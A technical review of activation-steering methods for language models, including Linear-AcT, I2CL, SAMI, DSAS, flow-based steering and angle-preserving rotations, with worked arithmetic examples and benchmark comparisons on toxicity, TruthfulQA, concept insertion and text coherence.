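The edit in the last row calculates the factor from the activation's direction, using a learned vector for each site. It closed most of the gap to steering vectors, so the main weakness of fixed factors here is that they don't change with the input. All three edits used the same training settings, though, and other settings might suit fixed factors better. The largest models in these experiments had about 1.5 billion parameters.

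*From Concepts to Components* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2025) found that in larger models, one factor shared by a few heads can be enough. Its method, scalar attention module intervention (SAMI), starts with a vector that represents a concept and selects the 3 to 10 heads whose outputs point closest to the vector's direction. It then multiplies these heads' outputs by the same factor, β.

The clearest result is about which language a model replies in. Su and colleagues took a vector for "French" from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many directions, some with a recognisable meaning. They used the vector to choose five heads in Gemma 2 2B and set β to −1. On 3,188 questions in French, the share of replies in French fell from 85.35% to 1.66%. Adding the same vector as a steering vector lowered the share to 3.98% at the best strength they tried.

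Setting β = 0 removes the heads' contribution, but other components can still push towards French. β = −1 reverses the contribution, so it also cancels an equal amount of the other components' push. A blend of o and a zero vector can't do this, because its factor on o never goes below 0.

Amplification had smaller benefits. Su and colleagues chose five heads related to step-by-step reasoning and tuned β for each model by trial and error. On GSM8K, β = 1.4 raised Llama 3.1 8B from 84.61% to 85.44%, and β = 1.2 raised Gemma 7B from 54.36% to 56.71%. The gain for Llama is only about 11 questions out of 1,319, so the search over β could have produced it by luck. Llama's score fell by 1.8 points on one of two coding benchmarks.

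Extreme factors break the model's replies. When Su and colleagues multiplied the heads for "San Francisco" by 10,000 and asked for five cities in California, the model kept repeating San Francisco. With β = −1, its list included New York and London, so the heads evidently supplied more than the name of one city.

Scaling can do much more when each number in an activation has its own factor. (IA)³, an older training method, learns such factors for keys, values and activations inside the MLPs. On Park and colleagues' four benchmarks, it averaged 57.5% with Llama 3.1 8B, a point below SITE, but it needs about 524,000 factors, compared with SITE's 1,024 weights.

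### How I2CL ranks in later tests

*Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Choi and Sohn, 2026) retested I2CL on eight of its nine original tasks, with about 30 examples per task. It compared I2CL's starting weights with calibrated ones, which shows how much of the gain comes from learning the weights. The "replacement" column is Hendel and colleagues' method, which overwrites the residual stream at one position. All figures are average accuracies in per cent.

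| Model | No examples | I2CL, starting weights | I2CL, calibrated | Replacement | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60.4 | 62.6 | 77.3 | 65.8 | 75.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.2 | 60.4 | 80.5 | 69.4 | 83.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 | 66.4 | 71.8 | 70.8 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.2 | 62.9 | 68.8 | 68.9 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.7 | 70.8 | 72.1 | 75.5 | 85.8 |

On the Llama 2 models, I2CL came close to prompting or beat it, and calibration produced nearly all of its gain. On the three newer models, I2CL trailed prompting by 11 to 16 points, and on Qwen3 it did worse than simple replacement. Setting the two weights separately therefore doesn't guarantee a better edit.

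Some of these scores look like failed calibration. On hate speech detection with Llama 3.1 8B, calibration lowered I2CL's accuracy from 62.2% to 50.1%, about chance for two labels. Li, Xu and colleagues reported 75.8% on the same task with the closely related Llama 3 8B. On that model, I2CL and prompting both averaged 72.2% over their nine tasks. Their paper gives averages of about 81%, but these do not match its scores for the individual tasks. I2CL may therefore need different calibration settings for different models.

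Kwon and colleagues also proposed a rival method, Linear Task Vector, which gives much more control over the original. It changes the activation after the last layer from o to o + Wo, where the matrix W is fitted so that Wo predicts the change that examples would cause. There is no separate t, and every number in the new activation can depend on every number in the original. Linear Task Vector beat calibrated I2CL on the three newer models, scoring 75.5% on Llama 3.1 8B, but lost to it on both Llama 2 models. Replacing Wo with the same average change for every query gave only 55.7% on Llama 3.1 8B, worse than no edit.

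I2CL also scores lower than SITE, whose weights do sum to one, on Park and colleagues' benchmarks (46.4% to 58.5%). This doesn't show that tied weights are better, because SITE also has a weight for every head and edits only the last token. Li, Xu and colleagues themselves suggested giving each head its own weights. Setting SITE's two weights separately, with the rest of the method unchanged, would be a much more direct test.

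## When is full strength the best setting?

Full strength can be best when an edit computes the new value from the original activation, because the result still reflects the current query. The input also has to resemble the unwanted text used to fit the edit. The main evidence comes from Linear-AcT, a method from Apple, which cut toxic output more than sevenfold at full strength (α = 1) with a small loss of general knowledge. Later tests found larger side effects when the method pushed a model towards a topic.

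### A new value that keeps the query

Replacing o with a fixed t removes r, the part of the activation that differs between queries. Suppose instead that the new value depends on o. For a single number in the activation, the simplest such rule is a straight line:

T(o) = ωo + b

If this number averages 2 on unwanted text and 5 on wanted text, and ω is 0.8, then b must be 5 − 0.8 × 2 = 3.4 to map the first average to the second. An activation of 3 is 1 above the unwanted average. The rule turns it into 5.8, which is 0.8 above the wanted average, so it keeps most of the deviation. A constant replacement turns every activation into 5.

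The blend is now (1−α)o + αT(o), which multiplies r by 1 − α + αω. The table follows two activations, 1 and 3, as α rises:

| α | Blend with the constant 5 | Blend with T(o) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 |
| 0.5 | 3 and 4 | 2.6 and 4.4 |
| 1 | 5 and 5 | 4.2 and 5.8 |

At α = 1, T(o) only reduces the difference between the inputs from 2 to 1.6, but the new value may still be inconsistent with the rest of the model's activations.

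### How Linear-AcT fits the line

*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) introduces Linear-AcT. The method runs the model on unwanted and wanted sentences, usually hundreds of each, and averages every activation over each sentence's tokens. This gives two lists of values for each coordinate (each number in the activation vector).

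The method pairs the sentences' values by rank because the sentences themselves do not come in pairs. It sorts both lists and matches the smallest value with the smallest, the next with the next, and so on. For single numbers, this matching gives the lowest total squared distance. This is a result from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement.

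Suppose four unwanted sentences give 0, 1, 3 and 4, and four wanted ones give 3, 5, 5 and 7. The deviations from the two averages are (−2, −1, 1, 2) and (−2, 0, 0, 2). Linear-AcT chooses the line with the smallest squared error, whose slope is

ω = (sum of products of matched deviations) / (sum of squared unwanted deviations) = 8/10 = 0.8

The original paper prints the squared wanted deviations in the denominator, which does not minimise the error. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) gives the correct formula.

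Because both lists are in ascending order, ω is never negative, but it would be zero if every wanted sentence had the same value. The best line would then be flat, and Linear-AcT would replace every input with the same constant. How much of the query Linear-AcT keeps therefore depends on how varied the wanted examples are.

Like Attention-Patching, Linear-AcT fits the layers in order with the earlier edits switched on. Toxicity on Gemma-2-2B was 0.56% with this method and 0.65% when every layer was fitted separately, but this difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

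### Older methods in the same formula

Rodríguez and colleagues show that many earlier methods also use ωo + b, with simpler choices of ω and b:

| Method | ω | b |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting selected neurons | 0 | average on wanted text |
| Mean shift | 1 | difference between the averages |
| AURA, which dampens neurons that detect toxic text | varies by neuron | 0 |
| Linear-AcT | fitted | fitted |

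Mean-AcT is a version of the mean shift. A blend with ω = 1 is the same as adding an ordinary steering vector, so limiting α to the range from 0 to 1 doesn't let a mean shift do anything new. It only fixes the scale, so that α = 1 moves the average all the way to the target.

A plain shift is exactly right when unwanted and wanted activations have the same spread. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, derive this for bell-shaped distributions in many dimensions. The best map there is

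T(o) = m_wanted + A(o − m_unwanted)

where the matrix A adjusts the spread and the correlations between coordinates. If the two sets have the same covariances, A changes nothing and only the shift remains. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reaches the same result for the special case of uncorrelated coordinates with a variance of 1. In Gemma-2-2B, toxic and harmless sentences had different spreads, which is the argument for fitting ω.

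### Results at full strength

For the toxicity test, Rodríguez and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts known to provoke toxic text, and a classifier judged the continuations. They also measured MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The table shows Gemma-2-2B, with each method at its best strength and in its best type of layer:

| Edit | Strength | Toxic continuations (%) | MMLU (%) |
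|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 4.17 | 53.1 |
| AURA | | 2.12 | 53.0 |
| Inference-time intervention | 8 | 0.74 | 52.6 |
| Mean-AcT | 1 | 0.54 | 51.6 |
| Linear-AcT | 1 | 0.56 | 51.3 |

On Llama 3 8B, Linear-AcT reduced toxicity from 5.80% to 1.35% and Mean-AcT to 1.38%, again at α = 1. The mean shift did about as well as Linear-AcT on both models, so these results support moving the average the whole way but give no evidence that scaling the activations also helps.

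Full strength is not the best setting at every site. When the team edited Llama's MLP outputs instead of its attention outputs, the best strength for Linear-AcT was 0.8, and MMLU still fell by 3.4 points. "Best" here means the lowest toxicity among strengths that raised perplexity by less than 1, where perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

The continuations stayed almost as varied as before. Self-BLEU, a score that rises when texts repeat each other's phrases, was 0.130 without an edit, 0.134 with Linear-AcT and 0.140 with Mean-AcT. One would expect this if differences between prompts survive the edit.

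The difference between α = 0.5 and α = 1 was clearest when steering added a topic to the model's output. For each of seven concepts, the team fitted a map from 700 sentences about other things to 700 sentences containing the concept. Gemma-2-2B then continued the words "Once upon a time", and a second model judged whether the concept appeared. With the football map at α = 0.5, the story was about a woman who played soccer on Saturday mornings. At α = 1, it was about watching football on television.

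With Linear-AcT, the concept appeared most often near α = 1, in a median of 87% of texts. Mean-AcT peaked at about 2.5, and inference-time intervention needed a strength of about 5 to match Linear-AcT. Both Linear-AcT and Mean-AcT fully match the target average at α = 1, so matching averages cannot explain why only Linear-AcT peaks there. Linear-AcT's scaling probably matters, because sentences about football are likely to vary less than a mixture of sentences about other things, which would give many coordinates a slope below 1. Linear-AcT would then reduce some of the variation that competes with the topic, while a mean shift would leave that variation in place and have to be stronger to overcome it. Checking the fitted slopes could confirm or rule this out.

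Above α = 1, Linear-AcT added the concept less often and the text quickly got worse. One possible reason is the factor on r in the formula, 1 − α + αω. If ω is 0.5, this factor is zero at α = 2 and negative beyond that, so the edit first erases the differences between inputs and then reverses them, whereas a mean shift preserves them at any strength.

TruthfulQA tests whether a model prefers true answers to common misconceptions. Applied to the outputs of all normalisation layers, which rescale activations, Linear-AcT at α = 1 raised TruthfulQA accuracy from 21.1% to 26.0% on Gemma-2-2B and from 25.5% to 33.2% on Llama 3 8B. Mean-AcT reached 25.1% and 32.9% on the same models. MMLU scores fell by 1.6 and 0.6 points with Linear-AcT. When applied to Llama's MLP outputs instead, Linear-AcT raised TruthfulQA accuracy by only about 1 point, and the MMLU score fell by more than 4 points.

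Full strength also worked best on two image generators. In Stable Diffusion XL, the share of images that a classifier recognised as having the requested style, such as watercolour or anime, rose from about 12% to 95%. The images kept about 80% of their similarity to the original prompt. Inference-time intervention worked best at a strength of 2 on this model and 1 on the other, FLUX. Adding the words "a pink elephant is missing" to a prompt, such as one for a plate of food, often leads image generators to draw the elephant. At α = 1, Linear-AcT usually removed the elephant but sometimes changed the rest of the picture.

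### Activations outside the observed range

A few hundred sentences provide little evidence about how to move unusual activations. When Linear-AcT suppresses unwanted text, it therefore edits a coordinate only if its value lies between the lowest and highest values recorded on the unwanted sentences. In the example, that range is 0 to 4, so an activation of 4 becomes 6.6, but one of 6 stays at 6 instead of becoming 8.2.

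This safeguard is most important when wanted activations are more spread out than unwanted ones, because the slope is then above 1 and the line would push extreme values further from the average. On Gemma-2-2B, Rodríguez and colleagues tried ranges from the middle fifth of the recorded values up to no limit. The full recorded range gave the lowest toxicity for Linear-AcT with a rise in perplexity below 1, and perplexity was higher without a limit. The good toxicity result at α = 1 thus depends partly on leaving some activations unedited.

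The safeguard also has drawbacks. It can change the order of activations, since an activation of 4 ends up above one of 6. A rule with a cut-off also can't be merged into the model's weights, while a plain straight-line rule can if α is fixed. The method has no range limit by default when it is used to add a topic.

### Treating each coordinate separately

Linear-AcT fits each coordinate separately, which keeps the edit for Gemma-2-2B under a megabyte. But the method ignores how coordinates vary together, so it can completely miss a difference between unwanted and wanted activations. Suppose the unwanted activations are (0, 0) and (2, 2), and the wanted ones are (0, 2) and (2, 0). Each coordinate takes the values 0 and 2 in both sets, so the fitted line is T(o) = o and the edit does nothing, even at full strength.

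*Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* (2026) describes the same limit geometrically: Linear-AcT can stretch the cloud of activations but cannot rotate it. The matrix A in the formula from Abdullaev and colleagues can account for correlations, but it has about 5.3 million entries for an activation of 2,304 numbers. They consider estimates of such a matrix too noisy and computationally demanding for practical steering.

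The paper's own method addresses a different problem, that a single concept may form several clusters of activations. It groups the unwanted and wanted activations into clusters, matches the clusters by optimal transport, and computes a shift between the centres of each matched pair. It then moves a new activation by a weighted average of these shifts, with more weight on shifts that start from nearby clusters. Each shift is constant, but the combined edit depends on the input.

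### Text that does not need the edit

Linear-AcT fits its map to unwanted text but applies it to all text. One of the four wanted sentences in the example has an activation of 3, which needs no edit, but the map still moves it to 5.8. The range safeguard does not prevent this, because 3 lies within the range for unwanted text.

The problem is clear when two maps run in sequence. In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) fitted separate Linear-AcT maps for concepts such as "night" and "elephant". A single map put its concept in 82% of texts on average. With two maps, each concept appeared in about 17% of texts, and both appeared together in only 1.3%. The second map had worked on ordinary text, but it now received activations that the first had already changed.

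LinEAS, an alternative to Linear-AcT, uses the same kind of straight-line maps but trains all layers together by gradient descent. It was slightly weaker with one concept, at 73%. With two maps, each concept appeared in about 52% of texts and both appeared in up to 19%, compared with 17% when the prompt asked for both. When both methods had only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences, LinEAS also reduced toxicity more than Linear-AcT on three of four models, though the gap was small on two of them. LinEAS took 564 seconds to train, compared with 16 for Linear-AcT.

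*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS; Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025) varies α instead. In each layer, a small classifier estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much a token's activation resembles those from unwanted text. DSAS uses this estimate as α in (1−α)o + αT(o), so only tokens with high estimates get close to the full edit.

With limits on how much perplexity and MMLU could worsen, adding DSAS to LinEAS reduced toxicity on Gemma 2 2B from 6.5% to 2.3%, compared with 18.5% for the unedited model. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the reduction was smaller, from 15.6% to 12.8%. The team often multiplied all the weights by a factor above 1. In a test on avoiding bananas, they doubled the weights, so a token with an estimate of 0.5 got the full edit. This doubling did not disrupt unrelated text. Given the start of a fairy tale about an old man, the model with DSAS continued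 the story, while the model with LinEAS alone at full strength switched to quoting an ancient Chinese text.

### Tests by other teams

Dixon and colleagues at the University of Oxford reran Linear-AcT at α = 1 and got toxicity results on Gemma-2-2B close to the original ones. On prompts from the same dataset, toxic output fell from 3.3% to 0.5%, and MMLU fell from 55.0% to 52.4%. The edit was less effective on Llama 3.2 3B, where toxic output fell from 3.6% to 1.9% and MMLU fell by 4.5 points.

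Adding a topic did much more damage. In a test of the same seven concepts as the original study, the concept appeared in 71% of Gemma's texts, but MMLU fell from 54.9% to 46.6%. On Llama, the concept appeared in only 25% of texts, and MMLU fell from 55.7% to 43.1%. The original experiment judged side effects by the perplexity of the generated stories, which could not reveal a loss of knowledge. The best strength for adding a topic can therefore be a poor choice for a model that also has to answer questions.

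Their own change to the method, which gives more weight to the wanted sentences that express the concept most strongly, made this worse. On Gemma, it raised the share of texts with the concept by about 1 point, but MMLU dropped to 26.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. One possible cause is that nearly all the weight falls on a few sentences, so the wanted values barely vary, ω approaches zero and the edit approaches a constant replacement.

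Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, used Linear-AcT as a baseline on AxBench, a benchmark that scores concept steering out of 2. They fitted each map to 72 examples with the concept and 72 without, and for each concept chose the best of 11 strengths from 0.2 to 4.0. The last row of the table shows their own method.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-AcT, one layer | 0.144 | 0.270 |
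| Linear-AcT, every layer | 0.187 | 0.161 |
| Difference of averages | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Flow-based steering | 1.025 | 1.185 |

On AxBench, Linear-AcT did far worse than prompting and no better overall than a plain difference of averages. AxBench is a harder test than continuing a story, because each response must express the concept, follow an unrelated instruction, and read fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response that fails completely on one gets zero. The smaller number of examples may also have hurt Linear-AcT. Since the best strength could differ for each concept, fixing α at 1 would probably have lowered its scores further.

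### Flow-based steering

Linear-AcT moves an activation to its destination in one step. The method that Jin and colleagues propose, FLAS, takes several small steps and recalculates the direction before each one. A neural network receives the current activation, the time since the edit began and a written description of the concept, and it outputs a velocity. Each step then changes the activation by

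velocity × (total duration / number of steps)

If the velocity were always the same vector v, this would be the same as adding v with the duration as its strength. If the velocity were 5 − o, two steps of length 0.5 would take an activation from 3 to 4 and then to 4.5, the same result as one blend with the constant 5 at α = 0.75. A learned velocity can change direction along the way, which neither a fixed vector nor a straight-line blend can do.

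Jin and colleagues trained one network on about 16,000 concepts, using only responses that express them. They varied the duration during training so that it could later serve as a strength setting. The network takes a description of the concept as input, so it also works on concepts absent from training. For these concepts, it scored 1.015 on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.762 for prompting. On Gemma 2 9B, it scored 1.113 and prompting scored 1.091, a difference small enough that the choice of test concepts could explain it.

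The network learned curved paths. Activations for different concepts first moved in a similar direction, then turned towards separate regions. The edits also varied from token to token. The total changes at different tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.29, whereas a fixed steering vector would give 1. A one-step version scored 0.837, compared with 1.015 for the standard three steps. The standard version also runs the network three times as often, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation rather than the curved path. That computation makes text generation about 1.5 times slower on the smaller model.

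A flow has no built-in equivalent of α = 1, because nothing marks where the edit is complete. Jin and colleagues used a duration of 2 for every concept. On the smaller model, extending it to 4 strengthened the concept further but made the text less fluent, so the best setting still depends on how much fluency a user is willing to give up.

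## Does a straight-line blend change the activation's length, and does that matter?

A straight-line blend usually shortens the activation, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. Rotating the activation towards the target keeps its length. In the most controlled comparison so far, length made little difference at moderate strengths, but at extreme strengths longer activations kept the text more coherent. Length may matter more when an edit shortens one attention head's output, since that reduces the head's share of the layer's total.

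### How averaging shortens a vector

Take two vectors of length 1 at right angles, o = (1, 0) and t = (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of √0.5, or about 0.71. A blend with α = 0.5 therefore turns o by 45 degrees and also weakens it by 29%. For any two vectors of length 1 with an angle φ between them, the length of the blend is

√(1 − 2α(1−α)(1 − cos φ))

The blend loses more length as the angle between the vectors grows. Halfway between them, it has 0.87 of the original length for an angle of 60 degrees, 0.5 for 120 degrees, and zero if the vectors point in opposite directions. The loss also depends on α. At right angles, a blend with α = 0.05 or 0.95 loses only 5% of the length, so this kind of shortening mainly affects the minority of SITE's heads with intermediate weights.

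If o and t differ in length, the blend can be longer than o, but never longer than the weighted average of the two lengths. In the toy example from the first section, o = (3, 1) has length 3.16 and t = (1, 4) has length 4.12. The blend with α = 0.25 is (2.5, 1.75), whose length of 3.05 is below both.

Full replacement can also shorten an activation, because a task embedding is an average of recorded outputs. For example, the outputs (3, 1) and (3, −1) both have length 3.16, but their average, (3, 0), has length 3. The squared length of an average equals the average squared length of the outputs minus their variance, so for outputs of a given length, greater variance makes the task embedding shorter.

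Adding a vector often does the opposite. Adding (0, 1) to (1, 0) gives (1, 1), with a length of 1.41. The squared length after an addition is

|o|² + 2s(o · v) + s²|v|²

The last term grows fastest, so a strong enough addition always lengthens the activation. Only a weak addition that points partly against o shortens it.

### What normalisation cancels

Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 apply RMSNorm to the residual stream before every attention step and every MLP. RMSNorm divides the activation by the square root of the mean of its squared entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. The division turns (3, 1) and (1.5, 0.5), which differ only in length, into the same vector, (1.34, 0.45). For this reason, *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) treats direction, not length, as what matters for steering.

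Normalisation only partly cancels a change in length. Attention and the MLP each read a normalised copy of the stream, but they add their results to the stream itself, which is not normalised. Suppose the stream is (4, 0) and the next component adds (0, 2), giving (4, 2). If an edit halves the stream to (2, 0), the component reads the same normalised input and still adds (0, 2), but the sum is now (2, 2), which points in a different direction. Later layers' additions therefore have more effect on the stream's direction when an edit shortens it, and less when an edit lengthens it.

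Normalisation helps even less when the blend is applied to a single head, because a layer adds up its heads' contributions before the next normalisation. If two heads contribute (2, 0) and (0, 2), the sum is (2, 2). If a blend shortens the first contribution to 71% of its length without turning it, the sum becomes (1.41, 2). Normalisation divides the whole sum by one number, which cannot restore the first head's share. Gemma 2 also normalises after the attention step, but the heads have already been combined by then, so the same limitation applies.

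Attention also blends the original tokens' output and the examples' output along a straight line, so a shorter result doesn't by itself mean that an edit should restore the length of a head's output. If the two outputs have equal lengths and are at right angles, a natural α of 0.5 shortens the result to 71% of that length too. A straight-line blend reproduces this shortening, while an edit that restores the length would make the head's output stronger than the examples would have made it.

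### Moving along an arc

Spherical interpolation, or slerp, moves along the arc between two vectors instead of the straight line. For o and t of length 1, it gives

[sin((1−α)φ) / sin φ] o + [sin(αφ) / sin φ] t

If the two vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, slerp with α = 0.5 gives each a weight of 0.71, and the result also has length 1. These weights sum to 1.41, so a straight-line blend, whose weights sum to 1, can't reach the same point, but an edit that learns its two weights freely could. For vectors of other lengths, the usual procedure is to scale both to length 1, interpolate, and multiply the result by the length of o. The mixing weight α is then the fraction of the angle covered. With α = 0.25, slerp turns o by 22.5 of the 90 degrees, while a straight-line blend turns it by only 18.4.

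Steering methods often fix the final angle instead of the fraction. Let v be a steering vector of length 1, and let c be the cosine of the desired angle between the new activation and v, so that c = 1 means perfect alignment. Let p be the direction, also of length 1, of whatever remains of o after removing its part along v. The new activation is

|o| × (cv + √(1−c²) p)

For example, o = (3, 4) has length 5, and its cosine with v = (1, 0) is 0.6. Rotating o toward v until the cosine is c = 0.8 gives (4, 3), which still has length 5. Because the length is fixed, the second number has to fall from 4 to 3 when the first rises from 3 to 4. Keeping the length therefore weakens everything in the activation that is unrelated to v, including information about the query.

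Addition can reach the same angle without this loss. Adding 2.33v gives (5.33, 4), which points in the same direction as (4, 3) but has length 6.67. If c₀ is the original cosine, the strength that reaches the target is

s = |o| × (c√(1−c₀²) / √(1−c²) − c₀)

*Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (2024) preserves length by reflecting unwanted activations across a boundary that separates them from wanted ones, then adjusting the result to the desired angle. Storing a separate reflection matrix for every activation would take too much memory, so the method uses one boundary per layer. SphericalSteer (2026), which *Steering Geometry* (2026) describes, instead moves an activation along the arc towards v, but only if the activation is closer to the opposite direction than to v by a large enough margin.

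### Rotating within a plane

Angular Steering rotates only a small part of the activation, the part that lies in a plane defined by two directions. Vu and Nguyen compute a difference of averages at every editing site in the network and choose the one most similar to the others as a shared steering direction, b₁. The second direction, b₂, is at right angles to b₁ and captures how the differences vary across sites.

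The method splits o into its projection onto this plane and the rest. It keeps the rest and sets the angle of the projection to a chosen value, θ:

o − proj(o) + |proj(o)| × (cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂)

Suppose o = (3, 4, 12) and the plane consists of the first two coordinates. The projection of o onto the plane is (3, 4, 0), with length 5. Setting θ to 0 gives (5, 0, 12), and setting it to 90 degrees gives (0, 5, 12). Both have length 13, like the original. The edit overwrites only the original angle within the plane.

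Vu and Nguyen rotate the normalised copies of the activation that attention and the MLPs read, at every layer. An adaptive version rotates only the copies that already point partly towards b₁. To measure coherence, they generated text at 10-degree steps around the full circle and measured its perplexity under the unedited model.

Preserving the length did not guarantee coherent text. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters stayed coherent at every angle, but without the adaptive rule, two 3-billion-parameter models often produced incoherent text over a wide range of angles. One of them, Qwen2.5 3B, had perplexity well above normal at more than half of the angles. The adaptive version kept perplexity lower and steadier. Vu and Nguyen suspect that smaller models pack several features into the same plane, so rotating one disturbs the others.

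### Separating angle from length

An ordinary addition changes both angle and length, so a comparison with rotation can't show which change matters. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, compared six edits that separate the two:

| Edit | Keeps the length | Reaches the same cosine at every token |
|---|---|---|
| Addition at a fixed strength | no | no |
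| Addition at a fixed strength, then rescaling | yes | no |
| Addition with the strength matched to each token | no | yes |
| Spherical steering | yes | yes |
| Turning every token by the same angle | yes | no |
| Spherical steering, then multiplying the length by k | only if k = 1 | yes |

The matched addition uses the formula for s above, so its result points in exactly the same direction as the result of spherical steering. For the edits that cannot reach the target cosine at every token, Aparin and Gaintseva searched for the setting that reached it on average. They tested seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on truthfulness, toxicity and two sentiment datasets. They applied every edit to the residual stream three quarters of the way through the model.

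They first trained linear classifiers, known as probes, on the activations to check whether the concepts are encoded in direction or length. Scaling every activation to length 1 changed a probe's accuracy by less than 1 percentage point in every combination of model and dataset. Probes that used only the length scored between about 45% and 58%, close to chance. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for instance, probes for sentiment in short film reviews scored 92.5% with the full activation, 92.4% with only its direction and 53.4% with only its length. These concepts are therefore encoded almost entirely in direction, although the model could still use length for something else.

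Length still affected how coherent the model remained. At high target cosines, matched addition had much lower perplexity than spherical steering, even though the directions were identical. The clearest test, shown in the table, fixes the angle and varies only the length. The middle columns give perplexity on ordinary text as a multiple of the unedited model's, and the last gives the average improvement on the steering tasks.

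| Target cosine | k = 0.9 | k = 1 | k = 1.1 | k = 1.2 | Task gain at k = 1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | 6.7 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | 3.5 |

At a cosine of 0.7, making the activation 20% longer cut perplexity by almost half, but perplexity was still more than 80 times its normal level, and results on the steering tasks had already passed their peak. At a cosine of 0.3, where the edit achieved most of its benefit with much less damage, length hardly mattered. Changing k moved the task gain by at most 2.5 points at any angle. The results are good evidence that length affects stability, but they give little reason to tune it at strengths people would actually use.

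Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a fixed length limits how much an activation can hold, so a strongly expressed concept crowds out everything else. The formula for spherical steering supports part of this. If o starts at right angles to v, a target cosine of 0.7 shrinks the rest of the activation to 71% of its size, and scaling by k = 1.2 brings it back to 86%. But the next layer normalises the stream, so it receives the same input whatever k is. The extra length can only help afterwards, by making the results the model adds to the stream count for less. This may be useful because those results come from a heavily altered input.

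One comparison in the study doesn't fit this account. Rescaling a fixed-strength addition to the original length barely changed perplexity, although it removed the same kind of lengthening that helped elsewhere. The prompt's first token may explain this. In the Llama and Qwen models, its activation can be far longer than the others, so a fixed addition hardly turns it. Spherical steering turns it to the same angle as every other token, which shrinks much of what it contains. Turning every token by the same angle also produced much higher perplexity than the rescaled addition, even though both preserve length. So perplexity also depends on which tokens an edit turns and by how much.

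### The least disruptive activation at a given angle

With more than two dimensions, many activations have the same length and the same cosine with v. Spherical steering picks the one closest to o. Aparin and Gaintseva tested others by turning the rest of the activation, p, by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). This raised perplexity by 22–23% on average, and by up to 43% when they turned p towards the directions in which activations vary most.

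Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, search for a better choice than the closest point. Their method, COAST, looks for the activation x that minimises

(x − o)ᵀ Σ (x − o)

while keeping the length and the target cosine fixed. The matrix Σ sets how costly a change is in each direction. Nguyen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 tokens of web text, and it makes changes most expensive in directions where ordinary activations are large.

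Suppose o = (0, 0.8, 0.6), v is the first axis and c = 0.6, and squared changes to the second coordinate are penalized nine times as heavily as those to the third. Spherical steering gives (0.6, 0.64, 0.48), with a penalty of 9 × 0.16² + 0.12² ≈ 0.24 for the changes to the last two coordinates. The point (0.6, 0.72, 0.35) has almost exactly the same length and the same cosine, but its penalty is 9 × 0.08² + 0.25² ≈ 0.12 because it changes the second coordinate less and the third more. If changes in every direction were penalized equally, the two methods would agree.

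COAST starts from the spherical solution and moves in small steps that reduce the objective without changing the length or the cosine. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the continuous version of this search reaches the best possible point, but they took only one step in their experiments.

COAST and slerp used the same rule to set the target cosine at each token, so that the comparison would be fair. The table shows results averaged over the full range of settings. Accuracy is measured on six benchmarks of 100 questions each.

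| Model | Accuracy, slerp (%) | Accuracy, COAST (%) | Perplexity, slerp | Perplexity, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.10 | 60.43 | 5.67 | 5.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.95 | 65.70 | 6.60 | 6.53 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.88 | 72.17 | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.41 | 71.39 | 2.81 | 2.80 |

The two methods performed about equally well. COAST was ahead on school maths with all four models, by 0.3 to 2.3 points, but with two of them it was behind by about as much on other benchmarks. Text generation with COAST was 0.9% to 4.0% slower than with no edit, and less than 1.5% slower than with slerp.

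The rule for the target cosine may help explain the tie. The rule multiplies the chosen cosine by the size of the activation's current cosine with v, so an activation with a cosine of 0.2 can only move to a cosine between −0.2 and 0.2. The edit can weaken or reverse the alignment but can't strengthen it, so most rotations are probably small. A better endpoint would matter more after a large rotation.

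Nguyen and colleagues also report that, with Qwen2.5 14B, the correlation between the cost and accuracy is below −0.9 on each of the six benchmarks. But the data combine weak and strong edits, and a stronger edit raises the cost and usually lowers accuracy. The correlation therefore doesn't show that lowering the cost at a given strength would improve accuracy.

### Is the length worth keeping?

The main argument for keeping the activation's length is that it normally varies little. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* reports that, within a layer, the length of the last token's activation has a standard deviation of only 2.5% to 7.3% of the mean in four models. The paper's method restores the length after each edit, and a version with straight-line geometry did worse on Llama 3.1 8B. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) found that rotation defended models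 against harmful prompts better than a matched addition that let the length change.

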